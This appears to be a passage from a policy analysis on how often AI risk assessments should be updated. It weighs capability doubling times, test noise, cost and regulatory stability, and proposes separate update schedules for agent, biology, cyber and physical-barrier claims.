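In its code of practice, as published in July 2025, the European Commission asks companies to send its AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, such as for a model that has not changed. Companies have to update a report sooner if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds.

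The table below applies the formula to these periods, with an assumed lag of one month for California and the EU. The real lag there could be longer.

| Document | Interval | Lag | Growth before the next one, if T = 8 | If T = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, shortest interval | 3 months | 1 month | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, longest interval | 6 months | 1 month | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
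| Internal-use summaries in California | 3 months | 1 month | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Model reports under the EU code | 6 months | 1 month | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| International AI Safety Report | 12 months | 2 months | 3.4 times | 7.9 times |

Growth between updates stays below a factor of two at either doubling time if the interval is three months, but only at the slower one if it is six. Companies can report this often partly because they write about their own models and don't need an international panel to agree. Their reports are also narrower than an official assessment, so these intervals are practical for one part of a baseline but not necessarily for a 200-page document.

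### The case against frequent updates

Frequent deadlines can make the evidence worse. Anthropic's early policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one set three days late and said the extra time had produced better results. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" of what a model can do.

This is a serious objection, because a poor test can mislead readers more than an old one. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a rushed test that understates a model's time horizon by a factor of seven, as AISI's low token limit did at the frontier, is as misleading as evidence that is 13 months old. The best reply is to keep thorough testing on a slower schedule and run a few standard tests more often. Officials can repeat a standard test quickly because they have already settled the method. Reviewers would then need to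 examine only the claims that the new results affect.

**Noise.** A short interval leaves less time for real change, so random error makes up more of the difference between two editions. Suppose that estimates of a time horizon are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and that the errors are independent. If the true horizon doubles every 4.7 months, about one update in four would wrongly show a decline with an interval of 2.7 months. With an interval of six months, it would be about one in 16. (The calculation treats the factor of 1.5 as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale.)

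The error can be much larger. The 95% interval around METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even if time horizons double every four months.

Officials can reduce the problem by testing old and new models on the same tasks, so that some errors cancel. They can also publish every result but change the main judgment only when the difference exceeds a margin set in advance, or when a second kind of test agrees. For a dangerous capability, they might accept more false alarms, because an unnecessary warning only creates some extra work, while a missed one could leave defenders unprepared.

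Updating every claim as often as the fastest-changing one would waste money. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, so running two a year would cost nearly $4 million if later trials were no cheaper. By contrast, each attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 in computing, or $850 for ten. Staff time adds a good deal more, although the same team can reuse its test for the next model. Because the cheap tests cover claims that change quickly, it is affordable to update claims on separate schedules.

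A company can't easily design safeguards around a baseline that changes every few months. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its own policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, one of which changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Each revision is also a chance to lower a standard. In Zhu's study of company frameworks, 75% of the changes to traced commitments weakened or removed them.

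Officials can avoid much of this by updating evidence and rules on separate schedules. A government could update its figures on cyber capability every three months while keeping the thresholds for action fixed for two years. A company would know in advance what it must do if a figure crosses a threshold, but not when that would happen. Changes to the thresholds should go through a slower process with public consultation.

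The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, assessors should revise their risk judgments when adoption changes rather than after every capability test.

Recent data support part of this view. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with the tasks that agents complete inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would affect the starting level but not the doubling time, so the update interval would stay the same. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, so real work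 was changing more slowly than the benchmarks implied.

Some of OpenAI's figures point to faster change, however. A METR-style curve fitted to its agents' success rates on tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling time of about five months. The 80% time horizon grows far more slowly on the same curves, as Naam found, but it is much shorter than the tasks in the data. The five-month estimate is based on only four percentages, all for tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate.

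Misuse also differs from ordinary adoption. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on an AI system, but a criminal group needs only a few willing members. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to update claims about jobs or public services slowly, but a weaker reason to delay updating claims about what a single attacker could do.

### A schedule for four claims

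The schedule below assumes a one-month lag, which is feasible for a short update on one subject. Where a doubling time exists, it also assumes a tolerance of one doubling.

| Claim | Routine check | Reasons for an earlier update | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: the length of software tasks they complete | Every 3 months | A model doubles the last published time horizon, or the newest models hardly ever fail the longest tasks | T = 4.2 gives 3.2 months |
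| Biology: how much AI helps novices | Every 6 months | A new trial reports results, a safeguard fails, or an open model matches one that needed extra safeguards | No usable doubling time; a trial every six months is a realistic aim |
| Cyber: the attacks that models complete unaided | Every 3 months | A model completes a range for the first time, or attackers automate a whole campaign | T = 4.7 gives 3.7 months |
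| Physical barriers: access to materials and equipment | Once a year | Someone finds a new way to make or obtain a controlled material | Slow change, with no link to task length |

This comes to 11 routine checks a year. Checking all four claims every three months would take 16, and the extra five would mostly confirm that the physical barriers still exist and that no new laboratory trial has come out.

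**Agents.** The interval uses AISI's calculation from METR's results at 80% success and applies only to software tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. A separate sentence on open-ended tasks could be updated every six months. It should state what counts as success, such as work that an employer would accept without changes, so that officials can tell when it has expired.

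**Biology.** Officials could run written tests on each new major model and use the results as a warning, not as a measure of what novices could do in a laboratory. The main claim should cover only the models in the latest trial, and a second sentence should cover newer ones. Every six months, officials would review the trials, written tests and safeguards together. If no new trial had come out, they would say so and give the age of the last one.

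**Cyber.** A routine interval of three months may be too long if AISI's token limit hid part of the trend. At a doubling time of 2.9 months, evidence four months old would miss a 2.6-fold increase. A shorter interval would leave little time for careful testing, so officials would have to rely more on early updates, for which they could adopt Anthropic's 30-day limit.

Under this approach, the first routine check after AISI's December 2025 report would have fallen in March 2026, and readers could have had the 4.7-month estimate two months sooner. In April, Mythos Preview's first completion of a range would have triggered an early update to the report, in addition to AISI's separate note on the model.

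**Physical barriers.** Most yearly checks would change only the entry's date. Officials should limit this entry to materials and equipment, and put practical know-how in the biology entry, which is checked every six months. If a single sentence about "barriers to making weapons" covered both, the part about know-how could go out of date months before its next check.
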